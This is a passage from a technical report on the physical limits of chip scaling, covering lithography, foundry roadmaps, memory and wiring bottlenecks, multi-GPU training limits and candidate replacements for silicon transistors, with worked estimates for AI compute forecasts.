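The numerical aperture (NA) is the sine of the angle between the axis and the outermost rays reaching the wafer, and k₁ measures how well the rest of the process works. For a repeating pattern, k₁ can't go below 0.25. A pattern with pitch p splits light into beams, and the sines of adjacent beams' angles differ by wavelength/p. Forming an image takes at least two of these beams, and the optics accept a range of sines no wider than 2 × NA, so p must be at least wavelength/(2 × NA). The half-pitch must therefore be at least 0.25 × wavelength/NA. In practice, a k₁ of 0.30 is demanding but realistic.

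| Numerical aperture | Half-pitch at k₁ = 0.30 | Half-pitch at k₁ = 0.25 | Largest area per exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 12.3 nm | 10.2 nm | 858 mm² |
| 0.55 (High-NA) | 7.4 nm | 6.1 nm | 429 mm² |

The tightest wires in the "2 nm" generation have a half-pitch of 11 nm. Printing them in one exposure with an NA of 0.33 would require a k₁ of 0.27, close to the theoretical minimum. The next target on the industry's roadmap, 8 nm, would require a k₁ of 0.20 at the same NA, which is impossible because it is below that minimum. With an NA of 0.55, the required k₁ would be 0.33.

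The alternative is multiple patterning, which divides a pattern between two or more exposures. To print lines at a pitch of 16 nm, a manufacturer can put every other line on a second mask, so that each mask has a pitch of 32 nm. If the second exposure lands 2 nm off target, gaps that should all be 8 nm wide alternate between 6 nm and 10 nm. Self-aligned patterning avoids this error by depositing a thin film on both sides of a temporary line and then removing the line, which leaves two lines in its place. Both approaches add deposition and etching steps to every wafer.

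High-NA machines print finer patterns, but the relative random variation in the number of photons grows as features shrink. At the roadmap's baseline dose, the variation is 1.7 percent for a square 12.3 nm wide and 2.8 percent for one 7.4 nm wide. If the coating absorbs only a fifth of the photons, the variation for the smaller square rises to 6 percent, enough to close a few holes or join a few lines among billions. Matching the larger square's precision would take 2.8 times the dose. High-NA optics offset part of the problem by sharpening the edge between light and dark.

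The larger aperture also reduces the depth of focus, which is proportional to wavelength/NA², by the same factor of 2.8. Wafers must therefore be flatter and coatings thinner, and a thinner coating absorbs fewer photons. To keep the angles at the mask manageable, the optics shrink the mask eightfold in one direction instead of fourfold, which halves the exposure area. This is a drawback for makers of AI chips, because they have to make a processor die larger than 429 mm² with two precisely aligned exposures or split it into smaller dies.

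At the end of 2026, chip makers are using High-NA machines mainly to develop later processes. Intel installed the first commercial one in 2024, and Samsung and the memory maker SK Hynix received theirs in 2025. Intel plans to use them in production for its 14A process from 2027 or 2028, while TSMC has no process that needs them through 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026). Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, told the outlet that TSMC could still get gains from current EUV machines and called High-NA "very, very expensive". TSMC's planned density gains are small enough for the older machines, so its delay doesn't by itself show that shrinking has ended.

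### What the manufacturers have promised

TSMC now releases a new process for phone and laptop chips every year, and a separate one with back-side power for AI chips every two years.

| TSMC process | Volume production | Main change | Stated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A16 | 2027 | Back-side power | 8–10% more speed or 15–20% less power than N2P |
| N2U | 2028 | Refinements to "2 nm" | 3–4% more speed or 8–10% less power than N2P |
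| A14 | 2028 | Second-generation nanosheets | 10–15% more speed or 25–30% less power than N2 |
| A13 | 2029 | A14 with every length cut by 3% | 6% less area than A14 |
| A12 | 2029 | A14 with back-side power | 2.3× the energy efficiency of N3P |

TSMC (2025) announced that A14 will have more than 20 percent higher logic density than N2, and Tom's Hardware gives a factor of 1.23. The imec roadmap implies almost exactly the same increase, so TSMC's plans fit the middle case for density.

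Intel is ahead of TSMC in putting back-side power into production and is taking the greater risk on High-NA. It said in 2025 that 14A would deliver 15 to 20 percent more performance per watt than 18A. That is 5 to 10 percent a year if the move from 18A to 14A takes two to three years. Samsung has planned back-side power for 2027 and postponed its "1.4 nm" process from 2027 to 2029. Imec sells no chips, so its dates are for when a technology could be ready, and no one has to build a factory to meet them. None of these plans includes a return to doubling density every two years.

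### Reading an announcement

*TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (Shilov, 2026) reports that A14 offers 14 percent more speed or 23 percent less power than N2P. A designer can't have both in full, because they come from the same improvement. At the old speed, the transistors can work at a lower voltage and so use less energy, but getting the full speed gain requires keeping the voltage up.

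The 2.3-fold claim for A12 seems to assume that designers always choose lower power. A rough check multiplies the power that remains after each step. N2P uses 36 percent less than N3E at the same speed, A14 uses 23 percent less than N2P, and back-side power saves another 15 to 20 percent if it helps A14 as much as it helped N2P:

> 0.64 × 0.77 × (0.80 to 0.85) = 0.39 to 0.42

Efficiency would be 2.4 to 2.5 times that of N3E. N3P already uses 5 to 10 percent less power than N3E, so the gain over N3P would be 2.1 to 2.4 times, in line with TSMC's figure. The same calculation with the speed options gives only about 1.4 times the speed at the same power, or 7 percent a year. Manufacturing should therefore contribute between 7 and 18 percent a year, depending on how designers use the improvements. In Dally's breakdown of past gains, based on real Nvidia chips, smaller transistors contributed 10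 percent a year, so 18 percent is better treated as an upper limit than as a central estimate.

The size of an advertised gain also depends on the baseline. TSMC advertises that A14 uses up to 30 percent less power than N2, but 23 percent less than the newer N2P. A forecaster who multiplies gains will count the same improvement twice unless each step starts where the previous one ended.

Density figures may refer to logic alone or to a mixture. Tom's Hardware explains that TSMC's "chip density" assumes an area of 50 percent logic, 30 percent SRAM (fast on-chip memory) and 20 percent analog circuits. The gains combine through the areas that remain. With logic 1.23 times as dense, SRAM 1.28 times as dense, as IT之家 reports, and analog circuits unchanged,

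> 1 ÷ (0.50/1.23 + 0.30/1.28 + 0.20) = 1.19

which agrees with the stated 1.2. If neither the SRAM nor the analog circuits had shrunk, the result would have been 1.10. A designer with a different mix of circuits should redo the sum.

Dates also need a definition, because they can refer to when a process is ready or to when volume production begins. TSMC originally scheduled A16 for production in 2026. It now lists 2027, and Zhang said the process would be ready in 2026 but customers would begin volume production a year later. Similarly, Elektronikpraxis' *TSMC plant A14-Serienstart für 2028 und CoWoS mit bis zu 24 HBM-Stacks* (2026) gives 2027 for A14's pre-series production and 2028 for series production. Other date changes are actual delays. In 2025 TSMC planned to produce SoW-X, a wafer-sized package, in 2027, but a year later it expected to produce it in 2029.

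### What has to fill the gap

To keep growing 40 percent a year, energy efficiency must rise 5.4-fold in five years. A12 would supply at most a factor of 2.3, so other improvements would have to supply at least another factor of 2.3.

Some of it can come from using less energy to move data. TSMC's *A Shared Commitment to Energy-Efficient AI* claims that making the bottom die of a memory stack in a logic process improves efficiency by 1.5 to 2 times. It claims 5 to 10 times for optical links, although the company's 2026 announcement gives a factor of 2 for a simpler version that goes into production first. These gains apply to only part of the chip's energy use. If memory used 20 percent of the total and links between chips 15 percent, the two improvements would together save 14 to 24 percent, making the whole system 1.2 to 1.3 times as efficient. Shorter number formats, better circuit design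 and software would have to supply the remaining factor of nearly two.

Price-performance has a larger gap to close, because using less energy doesn't make silicon cheaper. Density should rise by a factor of about 1.5 from N3P to A12 (1.15 for N2, 1.2 for A14 and nearly 1.1 for back-side power). A die of the same size would then hold 1.5 times as many circuits, each using 43 percent as much power, so the whole die would use 65 percent as much. Based on TSMC's own trade-off between power and speed, a designer could use the remaining 35 percent to run the circuits about 20 percent faster. The die would then do 1.8 times the work of an N3P die on the same power, a gain of 12 percent a year.

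Higher wafer prices will offset some of this gain. IT之家 reports that they may rise by up to 20 percent in 2027 alone. If an A12 wafer cost only 20 percent more than an N3P one, the gain per dollar would fall to a factor of 1.5, or 8 percent a year. Growth of 49 percent a year would require a factor of 7.3 over the same period. Design, number formats, memory and lower margins would therefore have to improve price-performance four- to fivefold, and several of those sources of improvement are running out.

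Bigger packages can't fill this gap, because they let processors communicate faster but the customer still pays for each processor. TSMC makes packages with 5.5 times the area of the largest printable die. For 2028 it plans packages with 14 times the area of that die, which would hold about ten large processors.

### From first production to trained models

TSMC began volume production of "3 nm" chips at the end of 2022, but Nvidia's first GPU in that generation, Rubin, did not arrive until 2026. Phone makers took the early supply, and GPU designers waited until large dies had fewer defects. Other AI chips will take longer. Tesla expects to mass-produce its AI5 in mid-2027, according to TechNews' *AI 晶片應用擴大，台積電 3 奈米版圖再延伸* (2026), an article on demand for the "3 nm" process.

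The wait between mass production and the first AI chips should be shorter for A16, because TSMC designed the process for them. IT之家 reports that Nvidia's Feynman GPUs will be the first to use A16 and that the first A16 chips should appear about a year after mass production starts. If A12 follows the same pattern, its first AI chips will arrive in 2030. Developers then need perhaps another year to fill a data centre and train a model, so A12 would start to affect frontier models in about 2031. If the wait is as long as Rubin's, that would happen in 2033 or later.

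TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in July that it now takes five to seven years to develop a process like A14, build the factories and reach large volumes (TechNews, *魏哲家曝先進製程進度！A14 於 2028 年量產，A13 與 A12 接棒 2029 年登場*, 2026). A laboratory breakthrough today would therefore have little effect on training compute before the early 2030s. Stacked transistors (CFETs) are further along, but if they enter production in 2033, as imec expects, the first models to benefit would appear in about 2035. For forecasts of advanced AI before then, CFETs matter much less than how well A16 and A12 perform in real AI chips. The first good test will be a comparison of Feynman's measured efficiency with Rubin's, in the same number format and at the same speed.

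## Checking whether memory and wiring limit the gains

A processor reaches its rated speed only if numbers arrive as fast as it can multiply them. Memory and wiring have generally improved more slowly than arithmetic speed, so a forecast based on FLOP/s alone can include operations that no program will use.

### Operations per byte

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a program performs for each byte (8 bits) it moves to or from memory. Dividing a chip's peak speed by its memory bandwidth gives the intensity a program needs to keep the chip busy. Below that threshold, the arithmetic circuits wait for data:

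> attainable speed = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

NVIDIA lists Rubin's memory bandwidth as 19.2 terabytes per second (TB/s). At 17.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, a program must do about 910 FLOP per byte of memory traffic to use the chip's full speed. Jon Peddie Research's *Rubin makes inference a rack problem* gives a bandwidth of up to 22 TB/s, which would lower this threshold to about 800. The threshold for the older H100 is about 600, based on the speeds used in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024).

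Suppose one layer of a language model multiplies its input by a table of 16,384 × 16,384 parameters, each stored in 8 bits. To generate one token (a word or part of a word) for one user, Rubin uses each parameter once, for a multiplication and an addition, which is only 2 FLOP per byte. Reading the table from memory takes 14 microseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.03 microseconds, so the chip runs at 0.2 percent of its peak speed. If it serves many users at once, it can read each parameter once and apply it to all of them, but it needs about 480 users to reach the threshold where memory no longer limits its speed.

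Long conversations increase the amount of data a model must read from memory for each new token, because it also rereads stored results for the earlier tokens. Each user has a separate set of these results, so serving more users doesn't reduce the amount read per user. Memory speed therefore limits most text generation. If a model uses 100 billion 8-bit parameters for each token, one Rubin GPU can generate at most 192 tokens per second for a single user, however fast its arithmetic is.

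Training on existing text is different because all the tokens are available in advance. If the GPU processes 4,096 of them together, the arithmetic takes 126 microseconds and moving the data takes 21, so arithmetic limits the speed. Reinforcement learning falls in between, since the model has to generate much of the text it learns from.

Shorter number formats increase a chip's actual speed less than its rated speed. Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers raises Rubin's rated training speed 8.75-fold, but its memory can deliver only four times as many numbers per second.

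### Why on-chip memory stopped shrinking

Designers avoid many accesses to external memory by keeping data in SRAM on the processor. A standard SRAM cell has six transistors. Four form two NOT circuits connected in a loop, which holds one bit, and the other two connect the loop to the wires used to read and write that bit.

Logic has recently become denser mainly because designers removed fins and wiring tracks from its cells, but an SRAM cell has little left to remove. Moving the power lines to the back of the wafer doesn't help either. Intel's engineers, quoted in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* (LaPedus, 2025), found that putting back-side power contacts inside the cell makes it significantly larger.

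The strengths of the six transistors must also be balanced. The access transistors must be weak enough that reading a bit doesn't flip it, yet strong enough to overwrite it. Random variation upsets this balance more as transistors shrink, and a chip with hundreds of millions of cells needs almost all of them to work at the same low voltage.

| Process | Densest SRAM cell (µm²) | Change from the row above |
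|---|---|---|
| Intel 7 | 0.0312 | |
| Intel 4 | 0.024 | −23% |
| Intel 18A | 0.021 | −12% |
| TSMC N5 ("5 nm") | 0.021 | |
| TSMC N3B (first "3 nm") | 0.0199 | −5% |
| TSMC N3E (later "3 nm") | 0.021 | +6% |
| TSMC N2 ("2 nm") | 0.021 | none |

The two older Intel figures come from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm Node*, the N5 and "3 nm" figures from David Schor's *IEDM 2022: Did We Just Witness The Death Of SRAM?* (2022), and the N2 and 18A figures from LaPedus. TSMC's memory cell is the same size in N2 as in N5, which entered production five years earlier. Logic area fell by 40 percent over the same period, according to Ahmad, Wong and Nishball (2026), in *ISSCC 2026*.

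N2 still fits more memory into a given area. TSMC's *Memory* gives a density of 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, 10 percent higher than that of the previous process. Other estimates of the gain are closer to 20 percent. Schor estimated N3E's density at 31.8 megabits per square millimetre, which makes the gain 20 percent, or 14 percent if the two sources define a megabit differently. Patel, Koch and Wong (2025), in *Intel 18A Details & Cost, Future of DRAM 4F2 vs 3D*, cite a claimed gain of 22 percent and attribute most of it to the circuits around the memory cells. Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all* had reported a smaller cell of 0.0175 µm², but TSMC's paper contradicts that figure.

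The gain came from connecting more memory cells to each bitline, the wire shared by a column of cells. According to LaPedus, N2's nanosheet transistors have a better ratio of on-current to off-current, so 512 cells can share a bitline instead of 256, and the memory needs fewer supporting circuits. Adding still more cells to each bitline would be difficult, because a longer bitline has more resistance and capacitance. TSMC already had to add circuits at the far end of the bitline to help write data.

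As logic shrinks and SRAM doesn't, memory takes up more of the chip. Schor calculated that a hypothetical design with SRAM on 18 percent of its area at "16 nm" would have it on nearly 30 percent at "3 nm". If the share is 30 percent at "2 nm" and logic becomes 3.2 times as dense by 2038, as imec plans, the density of the whole chip rises by a factor of only

> 1 ÷ (0.70/3.2 + 0.30) = 1.9

SRAM would then fill almost 60 percent of the chip. Stacked transistors could raise the factor to 2.3, since TSMC's experimental CFET memory cells are about 30 percent smaller.

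Designers have some alternatives. AMD bonds an extra memory die to its processors, which saves space on the processor but adds the cost of more silicon. Ahmad and colleagues report that MediaTek's ten-transistor cell is 22 to 63 percent denser than standard eight-transistor cells. TSMC has built DRAM within a chip's wiring layers, above the transistors. That early version held 63.7 megabits per square millimetre, less than twice the density of SRAM.

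### DRAM, stacks and layers

DRAM stores each bit as charge on a capacitor, with a single transistor to control access. This makes it much denser than SRAM but slower, and the chip has to keep rewriting each bit because the charge leaks away. Patel, Koch and Tanj (2024) calculate in *The Memory Wall* that DRAM density once doubled every 18 months, growing about 100-fold per decade, but only doubled over the last ten years, which is 7 percent a year.

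The capacitor in a memory cell must hold enough charge for the chip to detect, however small the cell. As cells shrink, manufacturers must make the capacitor taller and narrower. Its contact with the transistor also shrinks, and the wires that carry the charge gain resistance, so the signal becomes slower and weaker. Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the present layout would last only until a generation called 1d, expected within one to two years.

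Engineers call today's memory cell 6F² because its area is six times the square of F, the smallest feature size. Its successor, 4F², stands the transistor upright beneath the capacitor. At the same feature size, this would fit 1.5 times as many cells in the same area, but the gain is available only once. Samsung has shown a working design that bonds a wafer of cells onto a wafer of control circuits. Its upright transistors leak more current, which Ahmad and colleagues consider a key obstacle, but they still expect 4F² in the later part of this decade.

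High-bandwidth memory (HBM) gets around the slow shrinking of DRAM by stacking finished dies. Vertical wires run through the stack to a base die, which sits beside the processor. Because the distance is short, the stack can use thousands of connections. Samsung's latest version, HBM4, has 12 layers, 36 gigabytes and 2,048 data pins. At 13 gigabits per second per pin, its total bandwidth is 3.3 TB/s. Making the base die in a logic process helped Samsung lower the signalling voltage from 1.1 to 0.75 volts. This cuts the energy of each signal by about half, since energy scales with the square of voltage ((0.75/1.1)² = 0.46).

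SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* describes how chip makers get more from HBM by adding stacks, adding layers and moving to faster generations. Rubin's 288 gigabytes would take eight 36-gigabyte stacks of 12 DRAM dies each, or 96 dies in total. A Micron speaker quoted by Fireside Alpha said memory makes up 90 percent of the silicon in a GPU package. Stacking provides bandwidth and saves space, but it doesn't lower the cost per bit because every layer is another die to manufacture. It also makes AI chips depend on the supply of HBM.

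Monolithic 3D DRAM would build many layers of cells on one wafer, with some manufacturing steps shared between layers. Flash memory is already built this way, and one recent chip has 332 layers. Density could rise with the number of layers even if the cells stopped shrinking, and the cost per bit could fall again. Patel and colleagues expect a few generations of 4F² DRAM first, which probably puts 3D DRAM in the 2030s. It would mainly make capacity cheaper. To speed up text generation, manufacturers would also have to add connections to carry the data out.

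### Thin wires and long distances

A wire's resistance is its resistivity times its length, divided by its cross-sectional area. Halving both the width and the height quadruples the resistance of a given length. Capacitance per unit length hardly changes, because the neighbouring wires also move closer. A signal's delay is roughly half the resistance times the capacitance, and both are proportional to length, so a wire twice as long has four times the delay.

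A copper wire 11 nm wide and 22 nm tall has a resistance of 70 ohms per micrometre at copper's normal resistivity, and a typical capacitance is 0.2 femtofarads per micrometre. A signal takes 70 picoseconds to travel 100 micrometres along this wire and 7 nanoseconds, or 14 clock cycles of a 2 GHz processor, to travel a millimetre. Real wires this thin have higher resistance. Electrons in copper normally travel about 40 nm between collisions, so in a narrower wire they also scatter off the sides. A lining that stops copper from spreading into the insulator also takes up part of the width. Designers send long-distance signals through thicker wires in the upper layers and add amplifying circuits along the way, which take up space and use energy.

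Resistance slows a signal but doesn't change the energy needed to charge the wire, which is CV². At 0.7 volts, a wire 20 mm long with the same capacitance per micrometre takes 2 picojoules to charge. With random data, a wire goes from 0 to 1 in a quarter of the steps, so sending an 8-bit number costs

> 8 × ¼ × 2 pJ = 4 pJ

Rubin's rated speed and power imply that an 8-bit multiply-and-add uses 0.21 to 0.26 picojoules, including all overhead. Moving a number across the chip therefore takes at least 15 times as much energy as computing with it. Sending eight bits off the chip adds another 2.9 picojoules over TSMC's link between neighbouring dies, or about 30 over an optical link between buildings, based on figures from Ahmad and colleagues.

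*AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) says that AI systems now spend more energy moving data than computing. The share spent moving data depends on how often the chip reuses each number. A systolic array saves energy by moving each number a long distance only once, then passing it many times over short distances between neighbouring multipliers.

### Training across many chips

The largest training runs also have to move data between GPUs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled how far developers can divide a run among GPUs before moving data slows it down. A bigger run needs more GPUs to finish in the same time, so each GPU gets a smaller piece of every multiplication and performs fewer operations per byte moved. Developers can give each GPU different training examples, part of each parameter table, or some of the model's layers, but all of these methods require GPUs to exchange data.

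The researchers simplified the model to a stack of matrix multiplications and assumed 20 training tokens per parameter. They used a program to search for the fastest way to split a three-month run. Their threshold for a fall in utilisation was 80 percent of what a single GPU sustains, and H100s dropped below it at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

Further up is a barrier that no number of GPUs can overcome, because some steps have to happen in order. Developers update the model after each batch of tokens, and the data must pass through every layer in both directions before the next batch can start. With 100 layers, four multiplications per layer and a delay of 9 microseconds for each, one update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. Three months then allow about 2.2 billion updates. At 4 million tokens per batch, that is 8.6 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough for a model with 4.3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Training takes about 6 FLOP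 per parameter per token:

> 6 × 4.3 × 10¹⁴ × 8.6 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2 × 10³¹ FLOP

Doubling the batch size would double both the tokens and the parameters, which would quadruple the limit. Cutting the delay to a tenth would raise the limit a hundredfold.

| Change from the H100 baseline | Run size at which utilisation falls (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| Nvidia's fast NVLink connections between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ |
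| Both | 5 × 10³¹ |
| Batch size grows faster with training compute | 3 × 10³³ |

The last row depends on algorithms. Larger batches give a more accurate estimate of how to change the parameters, but beyond a critical size the extra accuracy barely helps. The baseline assumes that this size grows as training compute to the power 1/6. DeepSeek researchers found a power of about 1/3, though many of their models were small for the amount of data they used. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the resulting threshold rather optimistic. Their model ignores hardware failures, which would lower all the thresholds.

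NVLink connects eight GPUs in a standard H100 server and 72 in a Rubin rack. Using NVIDIA's figures for the Rubin racks in the study's simplified formula raises the bandwidth limit above 10³¹ FLOP. Delays would then reduce utilisation first, at about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. For H100s connected by NVLink throughout, the full simulation gave a lower threshold than the formula, so 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ FLOP is a more cautious estimate for Rubin.

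Electricity and money may limit developers at a similar scale. NVIDIA rates 100 megawatts of Rubin systems at 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, so a 10-gigawatt site at one-third utilisation would perform about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. The earlier estimate of 2.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP was for 16-bit arithmetic at a site where only 40 percent of the energy reaches the GPUs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

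### Discounting the headline speed

A forecaster should start by excluding operations that the chip skips. Rubin has two 4-bit ratings, one for training and a higher one for running models. The higher rating assumes sparsity, which means it counts skipped operations, so the training rating is safer to use.

The next adjustment depends on what the chips will do. The Micron speaker estimated that computing speed triples every two years while HBM bandwidth doubles. Over six years, arithmetic would become 27 times as fast and memory 8 times. If memory accounts for 26 percent of the running time at the start, as *Defying Moore* estimated for language models, and arithmetic for the rest, the speedup is

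> 1 ÷ (0.74/27 + 0.26/8) ≈ 17

| Use of the chips | Speedup over six years | Share of the headline gain |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic alone | 27× | 100% |
| Mixed work, 26% memory at the start | 17× | 62% |
| Text generation limited by memory | 8× | 30% |

The middle row is equivalent to lowering utilisation from 33 to about 21 percent in the formula for training compute. This is a pessimistic case for training on existing text, because developers can choose larger batches and redesign models to move less data. A forecaster who extrapolates measured performance instead of peak ratings should not apply this discount, because the measurements already include time spent waiting for memory.

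The choice of number format can turn the discount into an increase. From the H100 to Rubin, memory bandwidth rose 5.7-fold, while 8-bit speed rose 8.75-fold and 16-bit speed rose 4-fold. A forecast in 16-bit FLOP/s would therefore have underestimated the progress in text generation. Epoch AI similarly found that capacity for running AI agents grew faster than raw computation.

The gains need no further discount for communication in training runs below about 10²⁹ FLOP on Rubin-class systems. Above that size, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect utilisation to fall roughly as the cube root or fourth root of the number of GPUs while bandwidth is the limit, so ten times as many GPUs would do 4.6 to 5.6 times as much work. Once communication delays are the limit, adding GPUs no longer increases the amount of work done.

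## Judging technologies that would replace the silicon transistor

Replacing the silicon transistor would improve an AI chip by less than it improved the transistor, because memory delays and the same thin wires would still limit the chip. Forecasters still need to consider replacements, because the largest projected gains depend on them. Forethought's estimate of energy efficiency, for example, is four orders of magnitude above what silicon logic can reach. Laboratories often announce new kinds of transistor, but very few have reached a product.

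### Five tests

| Test | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| Device | Many transistors match silicon ones of the same size in current and leakage |
| Circuit | A processor or memory runs programs at a useful speed |
| Wafer | Nearly every transistor works across a full-size wafer |
| Factory | A manufacturer gives outside designers the rules and models they need to use the process |
| Cost | Customers choose the product over silicon at the price offered |

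A technology's chance of commercial success is the product of its chances of passing each remaining test, given success in the ones before it. A technology that has passed only the first test, with a 50 percent chance at each of the other four, has a 6 percent chance overall (0.5⁴). With a 70 percent chance at each, it has a 24 percent chance overall. It also has to pass them all before the forecast's end date, which lowers the chance further.

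Even the first test is hard to apply, because laboratories tend to publish their best device rather than a typical one. *Chips in the Flatland* (Trakarnvanich, Sanchali and colleagues, 2026), a review of atom-thin semiconductors, proposes a stricter standard, which no published result has met. New transistors with gates shorter than 10 nm should match or beat silicon on at least three of five measures: current at equal leakage, sharpness of switching, resistance to the drain's influence, contact resistance, and variation across a sample of about 100 devices.

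### Channels a few atoms thick

Molybdenum disulphide (MoS₂) forms sheets about 0.65 nm thick, with a layer of molybdenum atoms between two layers of sulphur. Silicon that thin conducts badly because electrons scatter off its rough surfaces. A sheet of MoS₂ has no broken bonds on its surface, so electrons still move through it fairly well.

Thin channels are easier for the gate to control. In the earlier formula, replacing a 6 nm silicon sheet with a 0.65 nm sheet of MoS₂ cuts λ, the reach of the drain's field, from 3 nm to 1 nm, even without allowing for the lower permittivity of MoS₂. The drain's influence in the middle of a channel 6 nm long then falls from 37 to 5 percent. But a shorter gate would save little area unless the contacts and spacers shrank too.

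Stacking transistors offers a larger gain in density. Manufacturers can add many atom-thin materials to a wafer at below 400 °C, which is cool enough not to damage finished silicon circuits underneath. Trakarnvanich and colleagues cite simulations in which stacked transistors with atom-thin channels fit ten times as many circuits into the same area as silicon nanosheets. But in other simulations in their review, atom-thin circuits switched more slowly than advanced silicon and usually used more energy per switch.

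The circuits built so far are tiny. The table also includes nanotube circuits, for comparison.

| Circuit | Channel | Transistors | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-bit processor, 2017 | MoS₂ | 115 | 2–20 kHz (estimated) |
| RV32-WUJI processor, 2025 | MoS₂ | 5,900 | 1 kHz, 0.43 milliwatts |
| Stacked SRAM, 2025 | Atom-thin layers | 6,144 | About a kilobit |
| RV16X-NANO processor, 2019 | Carbon nanotubes | Over 14,000 | Ran a short 16-bit program |
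| Tensor processor, 2024 | Carbon nanotubes | 3,000 | 295 microwatts |

Other teams have built MoS₂ chips of similar size. MAGIC-1000, from Nanjing University, Suzhou Laboratory and Huawei, has more than 1,400 transistors, according to Electronics For You's *2D Chip Opens New Path for Computing*.

RV32-WUJI, built at Fudan University, runs a standard set of 32-bit instructions but processes one bit per clock cycle. At 1 kHz it can therefore do about 31 additions per second. Its channels are 3 micrometres long, 250 times the length of a modern gate, and it has only n-type transistors. The Intel 4004 of 1971, with fewer than half as many transistors, ran about 700 times as fast.

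Yield is a bigger obstacle than speed. Semiconductor Today's *RISC processor based on 2D semiconductor FETs* (2025) reports that 99.92 percent of Fudan's transistors worked. If failures were independent, 40 percent of circuits with 1,152 transistors would work (0.9992¹¹⁵²). Only 7 percent of the team's registers of that size worked, so faulty wiring or mismatched transistors probably caused further failures. The team blamed its cleanroom and tools, which is plausible for a university. But for half of all chips with 100 billion transistors to work without spare circuits, only about seven transistors in a trillion could fail, and Fudan's failure rate is 100 million times higher than that.

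Contacts are also a problem, because current has to pass from a metal into a sheet with almost no thickness. Trakarnvanich and colleagues give the best contact resistance for n-type MoS₂ as 123 ohm-micrometres, using bismuth. At a current of 1 milliampere per micrometre of width, each contact loses 0.12 volts, so a transistor's two contacts use about a third of a 0.7-volt supply. Antimony withstands heat better but gives 660 ohm-micrometres. P-type transistors need a different material, usually tungsten diselenide, and reach 230 to 642 ohm-micrometres only with special chemical treatments.

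The most important advance so far came in June 2026, when imec, TSMC and the lithography company ASML put n-type and p-type transistors on the same 300 mm wafer, the size that modern factories use. The gate pitch was 50 nm, the same as in Intel's 18A process. According to Design & Reuse's *ASML, TSMC and imec bring industry-ready 2D-material transistors closer*, 94 percent of the transistors worked, and the p-type ones performed nearly as well as the best laboratory devices. But a 94 percent yield is too low for even a small circuit, and the shortest channels, at 28 nm, were still more than twice as long as silicon's.

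Published schedules are optimistic. IT之家's *有助于突破摩尔定律极限，台积电等研发出单层二硫化钼MoS2顶栅极晶体管* (2026) reports that MoS₂ is expected to arrive with the A7 generation, which imec dates to 2033. In January, China Daily's *Shanghai readies launch of innovative 2D chip* (2026) described a demonstration line in Shanghai that was due to begin full-scale production by June. The line that opened in July was a pilot run by the start-up Yuanjiwei, according to Jiang's *Chinese chip start-up launches 8-inch production line pilot for 2D chips* (2026). The company hopes to use it to develop chips equivalent to "5 nm" silicon by 2029, without EUV lithography. That would mean going from thousands of transistors to billions in three years, far faster than silicon ever progressed.

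Trakarnvanich and colleagues, who work on these materials, don't expect them to replace silicon in the fastest processors in the foreseeable future. They consider layers added on top of silicon chips more realistic.

### Carbon nanotubes

A carbon nanotube is a sheet of carbon atoms rolled into a cylinder about a nanometre wide. Electrons travel along it with little scattering, and its small diameter gives the gate good control of the current. Peking University reports that its nanotube transistors, at a gate pitch of 55 nm, outperformed silicon ones from the "10 nm" generation. Nanotubes are thus ahead of MoS₂ on the device test.

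A carbon nanotube is a semiconductor or a metal depending on the angle at which its sheet of carbon atoms is rolled. A transistor's gate can't turn off a metallic tube, so the tube always conducts. Physics World's *Carbon nanotube 16-bit microprocessor takes computing beyond silicon* gives the required semiconducting purity as 99.999999 percent. The MIT team behind RV16X-NANO found that metallic tubes disrupt some combinations of logic gates much more than others. By avoiding those combinations, they could use tubes of about 99.99 percent purity, which MIT News describes as already achievable.

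That solution was enough for 14,000 transistors, but metallic tubes still waste power. A chip with 100 billion transistors and five tubes per transistor would contain 50 million metallic tubes at 99.99 percent purity and 5,000 at the stricter standard.

Manufacturers must also lay the tubes parallel and evenly spaced, but the tubes tend to clump together. A transistor 40 nm wide has room for five tubes at a spacing of 8 nm, and losing one reduces its current by a fifth. Silicon transistors avoid this problem because their channel is part of a single crystal.

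Nanotubes have come closer than MoS₂ to passing the factory test. *Fabrication of carbon nanotube field-effect transistors in commercial silicon manufacturing facilities* (Bishop, Hills and colleagues, 2020) describes making nanotube transistors in two working factories and cutting the time needed to deposit the tubes from 48 hours to 150 seconds. No large commercial product followed, although IBM had said in 2014 that it wanted nanotube transistors ready soon after 2020.

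Researchers have done good work on nanotubes in the seven years since the 2019 processor, but their circuits have been smaller. Peking University (2024) announced the first nanotube tensor processor, which multiplies tables of numbers. Live Science's *Specialist 'carbon nanotube' AI chip built by Chinese scientists* reports an efficiency of a trillion operations per second per watt, but that figure comes from a simulation of a larger design. Nvidia's Rubin is already rated at eight to ten times that efficiency in 8-bit arithmetic. According to TrendForce, the same university has since built a five-stage ring oscillator from stacked nanotube transistors.

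### Reversible computing

A different transistor could lower the energy of each switch, but any computer that erases information must still dissipate at least the energy set by Landauer's limit for each bit it erases. Reversible computing avoids the limit by never erasing information. Each step keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs, so the machine can run backwards and recover the energy it put in.

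In an ordinary circuit, half the energy CV² turns into heat when a wire charges, because the full supply voltage appears across the transistor at once. A reversible circuit raises the supply voltage gradually. If the ramp lasts a time T, the current is CV/T and the heat in a resistance R is

> I²RT = (CV/T)² × RT = (RC/T) × CV²

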